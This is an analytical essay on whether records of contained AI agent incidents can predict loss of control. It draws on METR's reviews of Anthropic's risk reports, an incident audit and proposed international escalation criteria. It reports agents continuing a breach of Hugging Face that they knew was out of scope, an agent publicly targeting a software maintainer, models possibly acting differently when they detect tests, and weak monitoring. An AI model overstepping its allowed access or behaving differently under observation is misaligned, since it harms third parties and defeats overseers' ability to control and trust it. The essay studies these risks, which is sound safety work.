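Everyday accidents provide evidence about how carefully people restrict what agents can reach, which also matters for loss of control. For example, the PocketOS agent found an access key in an unrelated file, which is evidence about how companies store their keys, whatever the reason for the deletion. If such accidents keep happening at companies that have promised to limit access, we should doubt similar promises about more dangerous agents. The accidents are therefore a reason to inspect those limits, but they don't give us the probability of losing control.

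Agents may also behave differently when the stakes change. An agent's behaviour, unlike a pump's, can depend on whether its situation looks like a test. According to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, METR (2026) raised this concern in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. If models can detect that they are being tested, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

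The incidents suggest that agents may or may not hold back when their actions have real consequences. In Bouke's audit, Google's Gemini stopped in all three of its intrusions once it had identified the target as real. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that every destructive command the agent sent to the company's cloud services only simulated the action. METR's investigation concluded that the agents "knew hacking Hugging Face was out of scope", but they continued the breach anyway, so their caution about destroying things didn't keep them within scope. An agent that ran the same commands for real could have caused an unrecovered loss without any lasting loss of control.

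The most serious objection is that today's agents couldn't withstand a serious attempt to shut them down. Some incidents on METR's list came close in severity to what an agent would need to do to set up a minimal rogue deployment, meaning agents that run without their developer's knowledge or permission. But METR judges that keeping one going against a high-priority effort to stop it is "well beyond the agents' observed capabilities".

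If people regained control because the agents couldn't have prevented it, 20 such events are not independent tests of whether control holds, so they can't support even the 14% bound for stronger agents.

Suppose there are 20 contained events a year, and the chance that an agent could withstand a shutdown effort is 1 in 10,000. The forecast is then one lasting loss of control every 500 years. If a new generation of models raises that chance to 1 in 10, the forecast becomes two a year. The record from before the new models would look the same in both cases, and the record from their first months might too.

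### Why a low rating may not last

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much current reassurance depends on models' limited capabilities. METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. It thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing some misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss, but considered this unlikely, partly because of the model's limited capabilities.

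In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR's October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed with "low" as a best guess, again mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

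A company's agents may have a clean record because they would not resist control or because they could not. If they could not, the record would be clean whatever they were inclined to do, so it provides no evidence about what they would do with more capability. The "low" rating may be correct for the models METR considered, but its main support weakens as models improve. METR estimates that task horizons are growing about tenfold a year. Task horizons don't directly measure the ability to resist shutdown, but such fast growth makes last year's capability limits a poor guide to next year's.

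Evidence about safeguards could carry over better if it didn't depend on the agent behaving well or lacking skill. Bouke mentions control evaluations, in which one team tries to get past the safeguards around an agent and another defends them. These are the closest equivalent to a backup drill. A company would still have to repeat them for each stronger model, and the results would be only as good as the attacking team.

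Outsiders may not be able to check the safeguards. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A forecaster who estimated the strength of that monitoring from the public version would probably have been too optimistic.

### Judging an event without a rate

Incident-escalation proposals set out how to judge how serious an event is and who needs to respond, without requiring an estimate of how often it will happen. Gomez and colleagues designed eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and compared them with the rules as of April 2026. The criteria sort incidents into "escalate", "alert" (other countries may need information or support) and "discard".

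If a developer loses control of an AI system, the incident is escalated immediately, even if nobody has confirmed any harm. Gomez and colleagues borrowed this idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Health officials don't need to estimate the chance of an epidemic first.

Other criteria are whether containing the incident requires several countries to cooperate and whether permanent damage in one country affects others. Investigators assess permanence by going through the four layers described earlier. Several small incidents with the same root cause can count as one larger incident. A near miss can also lead to an alert if it reveals a fault that could affect other systems.

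For the Hugging Face breach, these questions are easier to answer than the question of q. People stopped the agents, but the harm had already spread from the developer to another company. OpenAI didn't notice for days, which is a good reason to treat the breach as a loss of developer control. That would mean immediate escalation. Investigators could then ask what remained damaged and whether the same fault existed elsewhere.

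Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no international response. The incident they chose to represent loss of control involved a coding agent that researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code. That incident led only to an alert, although nobody had identified the agent's operator or the underlying model. Arguably, an agent with no known operator is already out of control. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might reach different judgements.

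The proposal still uses probabilities. Gomez and colleagues justify escalation before harm occurs partly by the likelihood of severe, irreversible harm if nobody acts. They also require that there be little time to intervene and that no single organisation can see both the danger and the resulting harm. Somebody has to judge what counts as likely, but a rough judgement about one event is easier to defend than a yearly rate for an outcome that has never happened.

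Escalation also depends on someone noticing the event and reporting it. Gomez and colleagues point out that the developer is usually the only one who can see the danger early, but has the least incentive to report it. In one incident in Bouke's audit, an OpenAI agent reportedly reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI detected this on 11 August, and the public learned of it on 24 September, 98 days after it happened.
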